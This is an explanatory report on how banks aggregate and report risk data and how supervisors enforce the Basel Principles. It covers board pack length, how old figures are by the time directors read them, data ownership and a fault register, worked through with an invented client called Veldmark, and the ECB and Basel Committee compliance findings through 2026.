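Directors receive their papers before each meeting in a bundle called a board pack. ASIC counted the pages in packs for board risk committees, the smaller groups of directors who deal with risk in detail. At the six firms in its chart, the average pack ran from 137 to 703 pages. The overall mean was 293 pages, or 211 without the firm with the longest packs. A meeting typically involved between 10 and 43 papers. The chief risk officer's headline report, which is supposed to pick out the main points, averaged 4 pages at one firm and 42 at another.

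Packs are also long in Britain. In 2019 ICAEW found that financial firms' board packs often ran to a thousand pages or more, with 300 to 400 for audit and risk committees. Its evidence came from interviews with directors, executives, company secretaries and firms that sell services to boards, which give a rougher picture than ASIC's page counts. In the United States, a director writing in Bank Director's *Board Packets* (2016) recalled packs of 50 to 60 pages in 1984 and had recently seen one of over 600 pages, with another 300 for the bank's parent company.

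Directors probably cannot read all of this. ICAEW repeats an estimate that people read 30 pages an hour and that directors spend four hours on a pack whatever its length, which covers 120 pages. At that speed the average Australian risk pack would take almost ten hours and the longest about 23. The 30-page figure comes from Board Intelligence's *In the boardroom size matters*, which bases it on the company's own advisory work. The company sells help with board papers, so it benefits if clients think their packs are too long. Pages also vary, from a single chart to a dense block of text. The estimate shows that a 700-page pack goes largely unread, but it is too rough to show whether a 150-page one does.

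Pantelides puts the average pack in 2025 at 220 pages, 27% more than in 2019, while directors' reported reading time stayed at about four hours. The number of board and committee meetings rose by 34% over the same period. If both averages hold for the same organisations, directors now face about 70% more pages a year. Since 2018, the wider research behind the guidance has gathered answers from 1,857 people at 1,676 organisations of all kinds, so most organisations are represented by one person. People who choose to assess their board papers may already be unhappy with them, and Board Intelligence helped produce the guidance.

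Three-quarters of survey respondents said their papers were easy to read, but 54% said the key messages were buried. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% found their papers easy to read but thought the key messages were buried. The survey also found that 47% thought their papers said too little about what the information implied, although Principle 9 expects reports to include more interpretation at higher levels of the organisation. And 63% were not confident that directors had read and digested the whole pack. None of these studies tested what directors understood after reading, so the evidence that long packs lead to worse decisions is indirect.

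Regulation is one reason board packs have grown. Board Intelligence found that among the packs that had lengthened, 92% contained more reporting on compliance and regulation, and 88% more on risk. Another reason is self-protection, since writers are more likely to be blamed for leaving out something important than for including unnecessary pages. ASIC could not tell whether the packs it saw were meant to inform directors or to spare the writers from deciding what to omit. ICAEW observed that handing over unfiltered information may reassure executives that they are hiding nothing, but called the practice "unhelpful and dangerous" because directors lose sight of the big picture.

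The materiality test could make this worse, because a cautious manager who reads paragraph 23 will include anything that could conceivably matter. A bank can still report clearly if it keeps the data complete and the report short. Staff hold every contract in the group system, the board reads half a page on Veldmark, and a director who doubts the half page can ask for the figures underneath. This works only if the bank can break down a total on demand, so a bank with weak data has to choose between a long report and one that directors cannot question.

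A page limit alone would not produce a good short report, because someone still has to decide what matters. ASIC doubted that a limit would solve the problem, and noted that firms often ignored the limits they already had. One chair had recently seen directors receive 900 pages for a set of meetings and thought 130 would have been enough.

### Who receives the report

Under Principle 11, a bank should get reports to all the right people quickly and keep them confidential. These aims conflict. If other lenders learn that a bank expects Veldmark to default, they may refuse to lend to the company and so cause the default. But if the bank restricts the report too tightly, the person who could stop the next loan may never see it. The Committee expects banks to check periodically that the right people are receiving reports on time.

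Sending a report to more people can also make it less frank. In 2016 one of the seven Australian firms routinely had its whole board at risk committee meetings, and by 2019 six did. Some directors liked this because everyone heard the same information. Others thought the larger audience discouraged detailed discussion and encouraged managers to bring good news.

Six of the seven firms held closed sessions of the risk committee, usually with no managers present or only the chief risk officer. Directors valued the chance to speak freely, but only two of the six firms kept minutes of all these sessions. Two kept partial minutes and two kept none, so a director who missed a session had to rely on colleagues' accounts. The most sensitive information can be lost this way even if a bank has a good distribution list for its written reports.

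### How old the figures are when directors read them

Under Principle 10, the board and senior managers decide how often they receive each report, based on how quickly the risk can change and how important the report is to their decisions. Principle 5 covers how quickly the bank can produce up-to-date figures. Both affect how old the figures are when directors use them.

The latest figures available to directors can be as old as the interval between reports plus the time it takes to produce one. For a monthly report, the interval is about 21 working days. If staff need 40 working days to produce each report, figures from day 0 reach directors on day 40, and the next set, from day 21, arrives on day 61. Directors' latest figures can therefore be up to 61 working days old, or nearly three months.

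| Report | Interval (working days) | Production time (working days) | Greatest age of figures (working days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 21 | 40 | 61 |
| Monthly | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Monthly | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Weekly | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Quarterly | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| Daily | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is realistic. In a review of 25 banks that began in 2016, the ECB found that monthly risk reports in many cases took 40 working days or more to produce. Its 2024 guide treats more than 20 working days as generally too slow for a monthly or quarterly report in normal times. The right production time still depends on how important and volatile the report's figures are.

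A bank that wants fresher figures should usually shorten production time first. The slow monthly report takes 40 days to produce, so staff are already working on about two at once, and its figures can be up to 61 days old. Making the report weekly would lower that maximum to 45 days, but staff would have to produce more than four times as many reports. Halving the production time would lower it to 41 days with no extra reports.

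Even the 20-day expectation allows figures that are two months old. That may be acceptable for home loans, which change slowly as a group, but it is no use for a client like Veldmark after a fire. Quarterly reporting is worse. The ECB expects reports on the results of a bank's internal assessment of its capital needs at least quarterly, and more often if the bank's size, complexity or risks require it.

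The formula also assumes that directors read a report as soon as it is ready. ICAEW found that directors usually get their papers about a week before the meeting. If the board meets every quarter and its report takes 20 days, the extra week raises the greatest age from 83 to 88 days. A bank that produces a report every month but shows the board only every third one is reporting to its board quarterly.

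Reporting deadlines also don't cover the time it takes to discover a problem. Some problems come to light only through an audit, and *What can be done about expanding board packs and information overload?*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), says audits at larger corporations can take 12 to 18 months. It gives the example of an investigation into bad financial advice at bank branches, which could take a year to appear in a board pack. Producing the monthly report faster would not shorten this delay much unless staff also reported what the audit had found so far.

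The Basel Committee expects banks to be able to report much faster on the most critical risks. These include credit exposure to a large company, derivatives exposure to trading partners, trading positions and limits, cash flows and funding, and urgent operational problems such as a system failure or unauthorized access. In a crisis, reports on critical credit, market and liquidity positions should be available "within a very short period of time", and some information may be needed the same day. Each bank has to set its own deadlines for normal times and for crises, and routinely test whether it can meet them.

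Faster reports are less accurate, so senior managers should also set accuracy requirements for crisis reports in advance. For instance, directors might accept a Veldmark figure within EUR 20m of the truth in an hour if the exact one would take until the next day. According to the Basel Committee's 2023 review, some banks have learned how to balance speed and accuracy through fire drills, which are tests that demand a specified risk report at short notice.

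A bank also needs a quick way to reach directors between meetings. ASIC found no standard process for this across the seven firms or within any of them. Sometimes the chief risk officer called the chair of the risk committee, who might then phone or email the other members. At other times the board held an impromptu meeting, or an urgent matter waited for the next monthly one. One risk committee had a written procedure for urgent matters, but the firm did not always follow it. ASIC advised firms to decide in advance whom to tell first, who will deal with the matter and how to record the outcome.

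## Who answers for the data and who checks it

A typing error in a client record in Frankfurt hid EUR 140m of the bank's exposure to Veldmark. Someone has to answer for that record, someone else has to notice when it is wrong, and a senior person has to make sure that both do their jobs. Principle 1 covers these roles inside the bank, and Principles 12 to 14 cover the supervisor's checks.

### The chain inside the bank

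The Basel Committee expects the board to approve the bank's rules for risk data, make sure the work gets enough money and staff, and oversee the senior managers who put the rules into practice. The ECB's 2024 guide lists 11 duties for the management body. Members accept accountability for the quality of risk data. They set requirements for accuracy, completeness and timeliness in normal times and crises, and follow indicators that show whether the data meet them. They decide what complying with the Principles means for their own bank and monitor the work to fix shortcomings. They also need to know enough about data and IT to do this, and to keep that knowledge current through training.

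When a whole board shares a duty, each member can assume someone else is handling it. The ECB therefore expects the management body to choose one or two of its executive members to carry out the data rules. It suggests the chief risk officer, alone or with the chief financial officer. The other members remain accountable.

| Who | Line of defence | What they produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
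| Management body | Above all three | Data rules, quality requirements and a budget | The whole group |
| One or two named executives | Top management | Progress reports on the data rules and repairs | The directors who oversee management |
| Central data office | The bank decides | Group-wide policies, measurements of data quality, and advice on how mergers or new products will affect risk data | The named executives |
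| Data owners | Mostly first | Definitions, checks and corrections for their own data | The staff who use the data, and the central data office |
| Validation team | Second | Regular assessments of whether the data and reporting process works | The management body |
| Internal audit | Third | Periodic reviews of everyone below the board, including the validation team | The board, usually through its audit committee |

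Reporting lines differ between banks. At one bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 case studies, the central data office reports to the board member who is ultimately responsible for data quality. The office tells the board and senior managers about delays and problems, measured against thresholds that the board has approved. Data officers in each business area sign off its key risk data.

Independent validation is a check of the data and reporting process by second-line staff who do not run it. They need expertise in IT, data and reporting, and they cover every significant risk and subsidiary. They don't have to repeat all the checks that others make and can test a sample instead. Several banks told the ECB that validation overlapped with internal audit. The ECB replied that the two are separate lines of defence, and that a bank's assessment of itself is not enough.

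The weak point is that the chief risk officer may both answer for the data rules and manage the validation team, so the validators judge their own boss's work. The ECB accepts this if the bank separates the duties, for example by giving them to different people and restricting what information passes between them. Internal audit is then the only check inside the bank that the chief risk officer does not control.

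### One fault from discovery to repair

The ECB expects each bank to keep a register of its data problems. Each entry should record how severe the problem is, its root cause, its effect in numbers if the problem is serious, who must repair or escalate it, the deadline, and the date it was actually repaired, with evidence.

At Veldmark's bank, the central data office introduces an automatic check in early March. It finds that 36 of Frankfurt's 1,200 client records, or 3%, have no group client code, while the bank tolerates 0.5%. The ECB expects banks to set such tolerance levels for their quality indicators and to have a documented procedure for when the data fall outside them. One of the 36 records is for "Feldmark Chemicals Ltd". An analyst calls Frankfurt and learns that Veldmark signed the contracts.

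She reports the breach of the client limit to the chief risk officer the same day, because that cannot wait for the data repair. Then she opens an entry in the register:

| Part of the entry | What she records |
|---|---|
| Severity | High, because the fault hid a breach of a client limit. |
| Root cause | Frankfurt's system lets staff open an account by typing a name, without a client code. |
| Effect in numbers | The group report showed EUR 500m for Veldmark instead of EUR 640m, which is 22% too low. The other 35 records cover EUR 280m of exposure. |
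| Responsibility | The owner of Frankfurt's client data makes the repair. If he misses a deadline, the case goes to the chief risk officer. |
| Deadline | 6 March for Veldmark's record, 30 June for the system. |
| Repair date and evidence | Blank for now. |

The root cause matters most, because if the analyst had written "typing error", Frankfurt would have corrected one name and closed the entry, and the next clerk could have made the same mistake. By 24 June the data owner has added codes to all 36 records and changed the system so that it rejects new accounts without a code. He submits the corrected list and a test log as evidence.

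The validation team then samples 50 accounts that Frankfurt has opened since the change. Two have no code, because staff uploaded them in bulk and the new rule does not apply to uploads. The entry stays open, and the case goes to the chief risk officer because the June deadline has passed. In September the data owner fixes this, a second sample has no missing codes, and the central data office closes the entry with that month's date. If the data owner could have closed the entry himself, the register would have shown a completed repair in June.

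### The margin of conservatism

Between March and June, the bank does not know which clients the other 35 records belong to. If some belong to existing clients under other names, the bank has larger concentrations than its reports show, and a single default could cost it more. The ECB expects banks to add a "margin of conservatism" where data are weak, as they are here.

The ECB sets no formula for the margin. Veldmark's bank could calculate its capital need for loans and contracts with companies twice. If it treats the 35 records as separate companies, it needs EUR 2,000m. If it assigns each record to the bank's largest existing client in the same industry, it needs EUR 2,030m. The margin is the EUR 30m difference, which the bank drops once it knows who the clients are.

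Nordea, a Nordic bank, told the ECB that such a margin would be very hard to apply, and proposed covering bad data through the capital that banks hold for operational risk. The ECB accepted this in principle but said the bank would still have to estimate each source of error separately, so the choice mostly affects how the bank presents the figure.

The margin gives managers a reason to repair data, since it ties up capital until they do. But it also rewards a bank for not checking its data. If the central data office had never run its check, the bank would have had the same bad data but no register entry and no margin. The margin therefore works only if validators, auditors or supervisors look for faults that managers have not reported.

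### What banks objected to

The ECB consulted on its draft guide for 11 weeks in 2023. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* answers 308 comments, most of them from banks and their associations.

Savings banks and the Italian bank UniCredit opposed naming individual board members, arguing that it would weaken the board's collective responsibility and limit banks' freedom to organise themselves. The ECB kept the rule because it had observed that naming one or two people helped the work progress and kept the board's attention on it, though it published no figures to support this. It made an exception for banks run by only one or two top executives, which may appoint senior managers with direct access to the management body.

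The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, objected that the draft drew directors into very fine detail, and wanted directors to rely on experts. The ECB answered that the board has to set its own requirements for reports, including requirements for the data in them. This only partly meets the objection. A board can decide that it wants client exposures reported to within EUR 20m of their true value, but it would need experts to turn that into a tolerance for missing client codes. Directors who can't read their whole board pack are unlikely to set such tolerances well.

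Banks also found the data owner's job too large. The draft made owners responsible for data from first entry to final report, and the European Banking Federation said no one person could master such a long chain. The ECB explained that each owner answers only for the data their own function enters or calculates. Frankfurt's client department therefore owns Veldmark's name, and the risk department owns the EUR 50m it adds for possible growth in the derivatives debt. Written agreements between owners cover the points where data pass between them. The final guide still contains the words "front to end", so a bank that reads it without the ECB's explanation could expect too much of its data owners.

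The Federation also argued that repeating the same checks along the whole chain adds no value in at least 95% of cases, and that checking at the end would be better. The ECB said it does not ask for identical checks at each step. But errors found late cost more to correct, and some cancel out in the total. If one loan is recorded EUR 20m too high and another EUR 20m too low, the total is right and a check on it finds nothing.

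Banks doubted that they could reliably quantify the effect of data errors. The ECB accepts an estimate or a test of how much the result would change, because managers need some measure of severity to decide what to repair first. It refused to set a ratio for adequate spending on data work and said it would judge spending case by case, for instance by comparing banks.

Banks asked for a transition period. The ECB refused because the Principles had been public since 2013, and told banks not to treat its guide as a chance to "reset the clock".

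### How a supervisor checks a bank

The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) shows how supervisors carry out Principle 12. It describes a review of 25 banks that began with self-assessments. Each bank described its systems, rated its progress, listed its gaps for each principle, and submitted a plan and a budget for closing them. Self-assessment requires little work from the supervisor, but banks tend to rate themselves too highly.

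The supervisors then reviewed this material off-site, from their own offices. The ECB had turned the Principles into a common set of checks so that the teams responsible for different banks would judge them in the same way. The supervisors also asked each bank to trace two credit risk figures from their source to the report. The ECB then compared the banks and sent each one a letter with its main findings.

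An off-site review relies on documents, which may describe a process that staff do not follow. In an on-site inspection, inspectors look for evidence that the process exists. At Veldmark's bank, they might try to open an account in Frankfurt's test system without a client code and see whether the system rejects it.

Supervisors run fire drills too. The one in the ECB's review covered liquidity risk. For Veldmark's bank, a drill on credit risk might run like this:

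1. At 9 am on Tuesday, the supervisor asks for the group's exposure to chemical companies by country and subsidiary, as of the previous Friday. The deadline is 5 pm on Wednesday.
2. The central data office collects the figures, and risk staff fill any gaps with estimates.
3. The bank sends its answer with a list of the estimates and manual steps.
4. The bank's internal auditors or validators check the quality of the figures and report on it, as they did in the ECB's review.
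5. The supervisor compares the answer with the bank's regular reports and asks about any differences.

The list in step 3 is as important as the deadline, because a bank with poor systems can meet the deadline by taking 40 people off their normal work. The Basel Committee found that some banks relied on laborious manual work when supervisors wanted extra data in recent crises, and doubted that they could keep it up through a long one. A drill also tests only the figures that the supervisor asks for. Principle 12 therefore covers tests in both normal and crisis conditions, including a sudden jump in business volume.

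The ECB also sends banks open questions on how they manage data, and at least one member of the management body signs the answers. A director who signs can't easily say later that nobody told the board about a problem.

### What a supervisor can do about a weakness

Principle 13 covers remedies. When a supervisor orders a repair it should set a timetable, and it should have a procedure for stepping up the pressure if the bank falls behind. The Basel Committee and the ECB between them describe these measures, roughly in order of force:

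1. The supervisor sends a letter that lists the weaknesses and asks for repairs.
2. It orders an independent review, for example by external auditors, which shows whether managers have understood the problem.
3. It limits the bank's risks or growth. It can also hold up a new business or an acquisition until the bank shows that it will be able to total the risks involved, or restrict payments to shareholders.
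4. It imposes a capital add-on, which is extra capital that it requires of one bank because of that bank's weaknesses.
5. It fines the bank.
6. It reassesses whether the responsible board members are fit for their posts and, in severe cases, removes them.

Supervisors have mostly used the first two measures and very rarely the more severe ones. The order of severity is only approximate, since a limit on growth that lasts for years can cost a bank more than a fine.

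Unlike the margin of conservatism, a capital add-on is set by the supervisor. Suppose Veldmark's bank has EUR 160bn of risk-weighted assets, meaning assets adjusted for how risky they are. An add-on of 0.25 percentage points would require EUR 400m more capital. The ECB can arrive at such a figure through SREP, its yearly review and scoring of each large bank, which takes the quality of risk data into account. The Basel Committee sees the add-on both as protection against losses and as an incentive. But an add-on doesn't fix the data by itself, and a profitable bank might prefer to hold the extra capital and put off the work.

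Removal works differently because it affects a person. It is easier to apply when the bank has named an executive responsible for its data rules, since the supervisor can then establish who failed to act. This may be partly why banks resisted the naming rule, although they did not say so.

### Access and confidentiality

Supervisors can do all this only if they can see the bank's internal records. Under Principle 12, they must have access to all appropriate documents, including internal validation and audit reports, and should be able to discuss them with the bank's external auditors. They may also order internal audit to do specific work for them. With this access, a supervisor can read the Frankfurt entry instead of relying on the bank's own summary, see that the validators kept it open in June, and check whether the board heard about it.

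A supervisor's standing right to read the register could also tempt an analyst to write "medium" instead of "high". Confidentiality reduces this temptation, because an honest entry will not reach the newspapers or other lenders. EU law binds bank supervisors to professional secrecy.

Under Principle 14, supervisors in different countries have to share some of this information. London's supervisor may see only Veldmark's EUR 320m loan, while the home supervisor, which oversees the whole group, is responsible for the total. They exchange findings within the limits of the law, often through a college, which is a standing group of one bank's supervisors. They are meant to discuss how good the data are in each part of the group and whether any country's rules stop data from reaching headquarters. They should also avoid examining the same thing twice.

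Confidentiality prevents outsiders from judging either the bank or its supervisor. The Basel Committee's 2023 report names the 31 banks that supervisors assessed but doesn't give their individual ratings. Investors, other lenders and the public therefore can't tell from the report which of these banks have weak risk data, or whether a supervisor has let a serious weakness go on for years.

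## What supervisors have found since 2013, and what they did about it

The Basel Committee has published seven reports on how far the largest banks follow the Principles. Banks graded themselves for the first three, which appeared before the January 2016 deadline. Supervisors graded the banks for the other four, and never found more than three banks that fully met all 11 principles addressed to banks.

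### The seven progress reports

In the first survey, in 2013, 10 of the 30 G-SIBs told the Basel Committee that they would miss the deadline, mainly because large IT and data projects would take years to finish. A year later, 14 of 31 banks said they would be late. Many had also lowered their own scores for governance, systems and data aggregation, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. They blamed delays, complexity and "scope creep" as the full impact of the standard became clear. Weeks before the deadline, the Basel Committee announced in its *Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015) that some banks would still not be ready, and called for an independent evaluation of the banks in early 2016.

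The first grades from supervisors came out in March 2017. The Basel Committee called compliance "unsatisfactory" because only one bank had met the Principles in full. MLex's *Banks' compliance with Basel data aggregation, risk reporting principles 'unsatisfactory'* (2017) puts the number of banks assessed at 30. According to the trade newspaper Investment Executive, supervisors expected one more bank to comply shortly, another 24 to comply by the end of 2018, and the other four to take longer.

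| Report | Banks covered | Who graded them | Period described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 30 | The banks | 2013 | 10 expected to miss the deadline |
| January 2015 | 31 | The banks | 2014 | 14 expected to miss the deadline |
| December 2015 | No figure in the announcement | The banks | 2015 | "Some" expected to miss the deadline |
| March 2017 | 30 | Supervisors | 2016 | 1 fully compliant |
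| June 2018 | 30 | Supervisors | End of 2017 | 3 fully compliant |
| April 2020 | 34 | Supervisors | End of 2018 | 0 fully compliant |
| November 2023 | 31 | Supervisors | June 2022 | 2 fully compliant |

The samples differ because the official list of G-SIBs changes and because the Committee has restated its earlier figures. The 2020 report covers 34 banks, but its chart shows only 33, to keep the comparison with 2017 continuous. The 2023 report compares its results with 29 banks for 2017 and 30 for 2019. The original 2017 report found three of 30 banks compliant, while the 2023 figures would make it three of 29. The difference is too small to change the overall findings, but the 2023 chart does not cover quite the same groups of banks as the earlier reports.

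### Forecasts that did not come true

The reports also record when banks were expected to comply, so it is possible to check those forecasts against what happened.

| Forecast made in | Source of the forecast | Date | Expected to comply fully by then | Did comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Banks | January 2016 | 20 of 30 | 1 |
| 2014 | Banks | January 2016 | 17 of 31 | 1 |
| 2016 | Supervisors | End of 2017 | 11 of 30 | 3 |
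| 2016 | Supervisors | End of 2018 | 26 of 30 | 0 |
| 2019 | Supervisors' survey | End of 2021 | 29 of 34 | 2 of 31 in June 2022 |

The first two rows count every bank that did not expect to be late. The last row adds up the banks by their expected dates in the 2020 report: 10 by 2019, 13 more by 2020 and 6 more by 2021.

Supervisors' forecasts in 2016 were no better than the banks' own, even though supervisors had seen more of the banks' systems than in 2013 and knew that banks had missed earlier deadlines. The Basel Committee explained in 2018 that banks had underestimated the work, above all on old IT systems, and that some had not shown the commitment they needed to finish on time. Supervisors had also raised their expectations as they examined banks more closely, so some banks in the 2016 forecast were working toward a standard that later became stricter.

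Since 2017 every bank in the sample has had a roadmap for reaching full compliance. The Committee asked for a timeline for closing each gap, dedicated money and staff, board oversight, and measures of progress. Supervisors can check a bank against its roadmap between assessments. However, a bank that is years past the deadline can still be "on plan", and the plans have usually been too optimistic.

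### How supervisors grade a bank

Supervisors grade each bank on each of the 11 principles:

- **4, fully compliant.** The bank achieves the principle's objective with its existing systems and processes.
- **3, largely compliant.** Only minor actions remain.
- **2, materially non-compliant.** The bank needs to take significant action.
- **1, not adopted.** The bank has not put the principle into practice.

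A bank counts as fully compliant only if it has a grade of 4 on every principle. The "two of 31" excludes a bank with ten 4s and one 3, as well as a bank with 2s throughout. Most banks had a 3 or a 4 across the principles in 2022, so the count makes the group look worse than its grades do.

In 2017, banks earned their highest average grade, 3.33, for distribution, which means getting reports to the right people. Their lowest, 2.60, was for the accuracy and integrity of their data.

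Banks' average grades changed very little from one year to the next. The largest change on any principle between 2016 and 2017 was 0.13, equivalent to four of the 30 banks in the sample moving up one grade and none moving down. The Committee pointed out that the averages did not show the progress of one bank, which fully met four principles in 2017 after meeting none in 2016.

In the 2019 assessment, average grades rose on every principle and no bank had a 1, but the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to none. This can happen if weak banks move from 2 to 3 while the best ones drop from 4 to 3 on a principle or two. The Basel Committee attributed the downgrades partly to deeper analysis and partly to the wider scope of the banks' projects. Nine banks still had a 2 on data architecture and IT, the principle on which most of the others depend.

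After that, progress stalled, and on some principles it went into reverse:

| Principle | Change between 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. Governance | More banks had a 4, but more had a 2 and one fell to 1. The average dropped slightly. |
| 2. Data architecture and IT | More banks had a 4. |
| 4. Completeness | The average hardly changed. |
| 5. Timeliness | The average dropped, and fewer banks had a 4. |
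| 6. Adaptability | The average hardly changed, but fewer banks had a 4. |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | The average dropped, and fewer banks had a 4. |
| 9. Clarity and usefulness | The average hardly changed. |

The governance row is the most striking because the gap between good and bad banks widened. Some had built mature systems of ownership and oversight, while others had not. The bank rated 1 had a better grade in the previous assessment.

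The principles on which fewer banks earned a 4 are the ones that a crisis tests. The Covid-19 pandemic, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all happened between the two assessments. Supervisors asked for detailed figures at short notice and could watch almost in real time how banks produced them. A bank that sends a sound monthly report may well have had a 4 for timeliness until somebody asked it for the same figures by the next morning. If so, the earlier grades were too generous and the banks had not become slower. The Committee does not distinguish between these two explanations, but it names tougher inspections and new information from the crises as possible reasons for the changes.

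### What outsiders cannot learn from the grades

The Committee does not publish grades for named banks, so outsiders cannot track a bank's grade from one report to the next. The one bank that complied in 2016 may or may not have been among the three that complied in 2017, and either of the two that complied in 2022 may have complied before. Investors therefore cannot check whether banks with poor grades later lost more money, and researchers cannot test which reforms raised a bank's grade.

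A bank's grade also depends on how closely its supervisor checked. Some supervisors reported in 2018 that what banks told them in off-site reviews and what inspectors saw on site "could be surprisingly different". If one country begins on-site inspections and another relies on off-site reviews, the first country's banks will probably get worse grades for data of the same quality. One supervisor changed its grades for 2016 after the Committee had published the averages.

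The grades also lack a common standard, because the Principles contain almost no numbers. Seven supervisors or supervisory regimes graded the 30 banks in 2017, and each had to decide where "minor actions" end and "significant actions" begin. Comparisons over time within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries, but the reports include neither kind.

The legal weight of a grade also varies by country. Some jurisdictions never wrote the Principles into their national rules, as the Committee acknowledged in 2023, though all of them support the standard. A bank graded 2 may therefore be breaking a rule in one country but only falling short of good practice in another.

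Banks often disagree with the grades supervisors give them. Some consider themselves fully compliant, and a few have done so for several assessments, even while running multi-year programmes to repair faults throughout their data. Supervisors called this "an interesting dichotomy". Most of these banks thought the Principles covered only a narrow part of their data, so they considered the faults they were repairing to be outside the standard.

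That is not necessarily bad faith, because banks have the primary responsibility for deciding which reports, models and subsidiaries the Principles cover. The invented bank that lends to Veldmark Chemicals might put 40 reports in scope and meet the Principles for 38 of them, or 95%. Its supervisor then tells it to include its financial and regulatory reports, which brings the total to 100. By the next assessment, the bank meets the Principles for 55 reports. It can honestly claim progress because 17 more reports meet the Principles than before, but its compliance has fallen from 95% to 55%, so the supervisor can also honestly downgrade it.

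### What the ECB found in the euro area

An ECB review of 25 euro area banks, some of them G-SIBs, found that none had fully implemented the Principles by May 2018. The ECB called this unsatisfactory and "a source of concern". The following month, the Basel Committee counted three compliant G-SIBs worldwide. The two findings are compatible because the ECB's sample did not include every G-SIB.

The ECB traced the weaknesses mainly to unclear responsibility for data quality. Its supervisors often struggled to tell what the business, control and IT departments were each supposed to do. Some banks had left important subsidiaries out of their projects. Others had begun large IT programmes with no clear scope or end date. The teams that should have validated the data were not always independent or large enough.

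Banks had not identified all the manual steps in their reports, and nobody independent had reviewed them. In many cases a check could find an error, but there was no clear procedure for correcting it. Some systems could not show one customer's individual transactions, an ability the Veldmark case depends on. Many of these faults cost little to fix compared with replacing a computer system. A bank can name an owner for its client data or write a correction procedure without waiting for new software, so old technology does not fully explain what the ECB saw.

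The 2024 guide tells banks to name one or two executives to carry out their data rules, which directly addresses the problem of unclear responsibility. But risk data, an ECB priority in 2016 and 2017, was still one at the end of 2024. In its priorities for 2025 to 2027, the ECB (2024) listed risk data among the areas where supervisors, after long work on the subject, would focus on getting banks to fix known deficiencies on time.

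The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) continued the effort. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB planned to monitor whether banks met its expectations on risk data and had resolved material findings. It would also inspect on site the banks that needed further assessment, and follow up on severe findings from earlier inspections. This programme is more intrusive than the paper-based review of 2016, though inspections still identify faults rather than penalise them.

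In August 2026 the ECB announced a change in how it handles findings of all kinds. The ECB's *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (2026) presents the change as part of a wider effort to make supervision less complex without making banks less resilient. According to Starling Insights, which comments on bank supervision, the ECB would from October sort its outstanding measures by severity, age and relevance to a bank's soundness. Supervisors could then "discontinue or simplify" the low-impact measures and monitor banks' work on the rest more closely.

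This could help or hurt the work on risk data. A bank with fewer trivial findings to fix has more staff for serious ones, and many banks have complained about being asked for too much detail. But the severity of a data fault is hard to judge in advance. A missing client code may look like a clerical error, but it can hide the fact that the client is over its limit. A supervisor who sorts findings by their visible effect might drop the ones whose effect the bank has failed to measure.

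The ECB's most recent announcements contain no sign that it has begun to use capital requirements widely to make banks improve their data. On 19 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would keep banks' capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. This does not rule out add-ons for poor data at particular banks, because one bank's requirement can rise within a stable total. On the same day it published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), which emphasises banks' financial and operational resilience.

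### Many letters and few penalties

For the 2023 report, the Basel Committee asked supervisors which measures they could take against weak risk data and which they had used on the banks in the sample. Supervisors had mostly sent letters and ordered reviews, and had very rarely gone further, "despite the lack of progress by several banks".

Over the years the Committee's advice to supervisors has been firmer than their practice:

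- **2017.** Supervisors should tell banks their results and give them "the necessary incentives" to comply.
- **2018.** Supervisors should step up their measures as required, including capital add-ons and restrictions on a bank's business. Some had already warned banks that slow progress could lead to a higher capital requirement.
- **2020.** Supervisors should take "appropriate measures" against delays. The detailed recommendations dealt mostly with communicating clearly and applying the Principles in proportion to a bank's size and risks.
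- **2023.** Supervisors should consider more forceful measures where banks had not repaired serious, long-standing weaknesses. The Committee named capital add-ons, limits on shareholder payments or business activities, and fines.
- **2026.** The January newsletter has no recommendation on penalties.

The Basel Committee says its 2026 newsletter is for information only and sets no new guidance or expectations. The newsletter commits the Committee to continued dialogue between supervisors and the industry, and it does not repeat the 2023 call for stronger measures. That omission is weak evidence of a change of policy, because the newsletter summarizes meetings with supervisors and banks and contains no grades, so a recommendation to punish banks would have been out of place. It also does not withdraw the 2023 call. But a bank that reads the newsletter, the Committee's most recent publication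 on the subject, will find no reason in it to fear a penalty.

The Committee does not say why supervisors held back, so the reasons given here are inferred. One likely reason is the standard's imprecise wording. A bank can challenge a fine or a capital add-on, and "the bank missed a 20-day deadline" is easier for a supervisor to defend than "the bank's data were insufficiently adaptable". In countries that never adopted the Principles as a binding rule, a supervisor would need some other legal ground. The roadmaps may also play a part, because it is awkward to punish a bank for being late after agreeing to its new timetable.

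Keeping ratings secret also removes a source of pressure on banks to improve. A bank rated 2 faces no embarrassment before its investors, and it does not know how far it lags behind any particular rival because supervisors rarely discuss results with several banks together.

### Why so few banks comply

Banks and supervisors agree that old systems are a large part of the problem. Banks named long IT projects as the main obstacle in 2013, and the Basel Committee observed in 2020 that the reasons banks fell short on data architecture had changed little. One project often cannot finish until another does. Mergers add further systems, and some foreign subsidiaries cannot join the group's system without major changes because they must also meet local rules. Banks were meanwhile adopting cloud computing and handing more data work to outside firms, which made it harder to check that the data were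 accurate and complete.

Technical difficulty is a good explanation for the missed deadline of January 2016, which came only three years after the final text, but a weaker one for the grades of June 2022, which came more than nine years after it. By then, some banks had substantially cut the number of their systems and brought their data together in central stores. The difficulty is real, but how long it lasts depends on how much a bank spends to fix it.

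Supervisors put much of the blame on budgets and boards. In 2023 the Committee found that banks' programmes often had too little money, too narrow a scope and too little attention from directors and senior managers. In 2018 it had found that senior managers at some banks did not know enough about the limits of their risk data, and that at other banks nobody with the proper authority had approved the rules for the data. The ECB had also found unclear budgets and weak project leadership.

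This explanation is plausible and comes from people who had seen the banks from the inside, but it rests on their judgement alone. Neither the Committee nor the ECB has published what banks spent or compared spending with grades, so there is no way to tell whether the banks with the largest budgets did best. A board may also have had good reasons to limit spending on data, which competes for money with preventing fraud or cyberattacks. In the 2026 newsletter, banks' representatives largely accepted the criticism. They described resistance to change, scattered responsibilities and inattentive senior managers at certain banks, and said that showing how good data saves money helps to get a budget.

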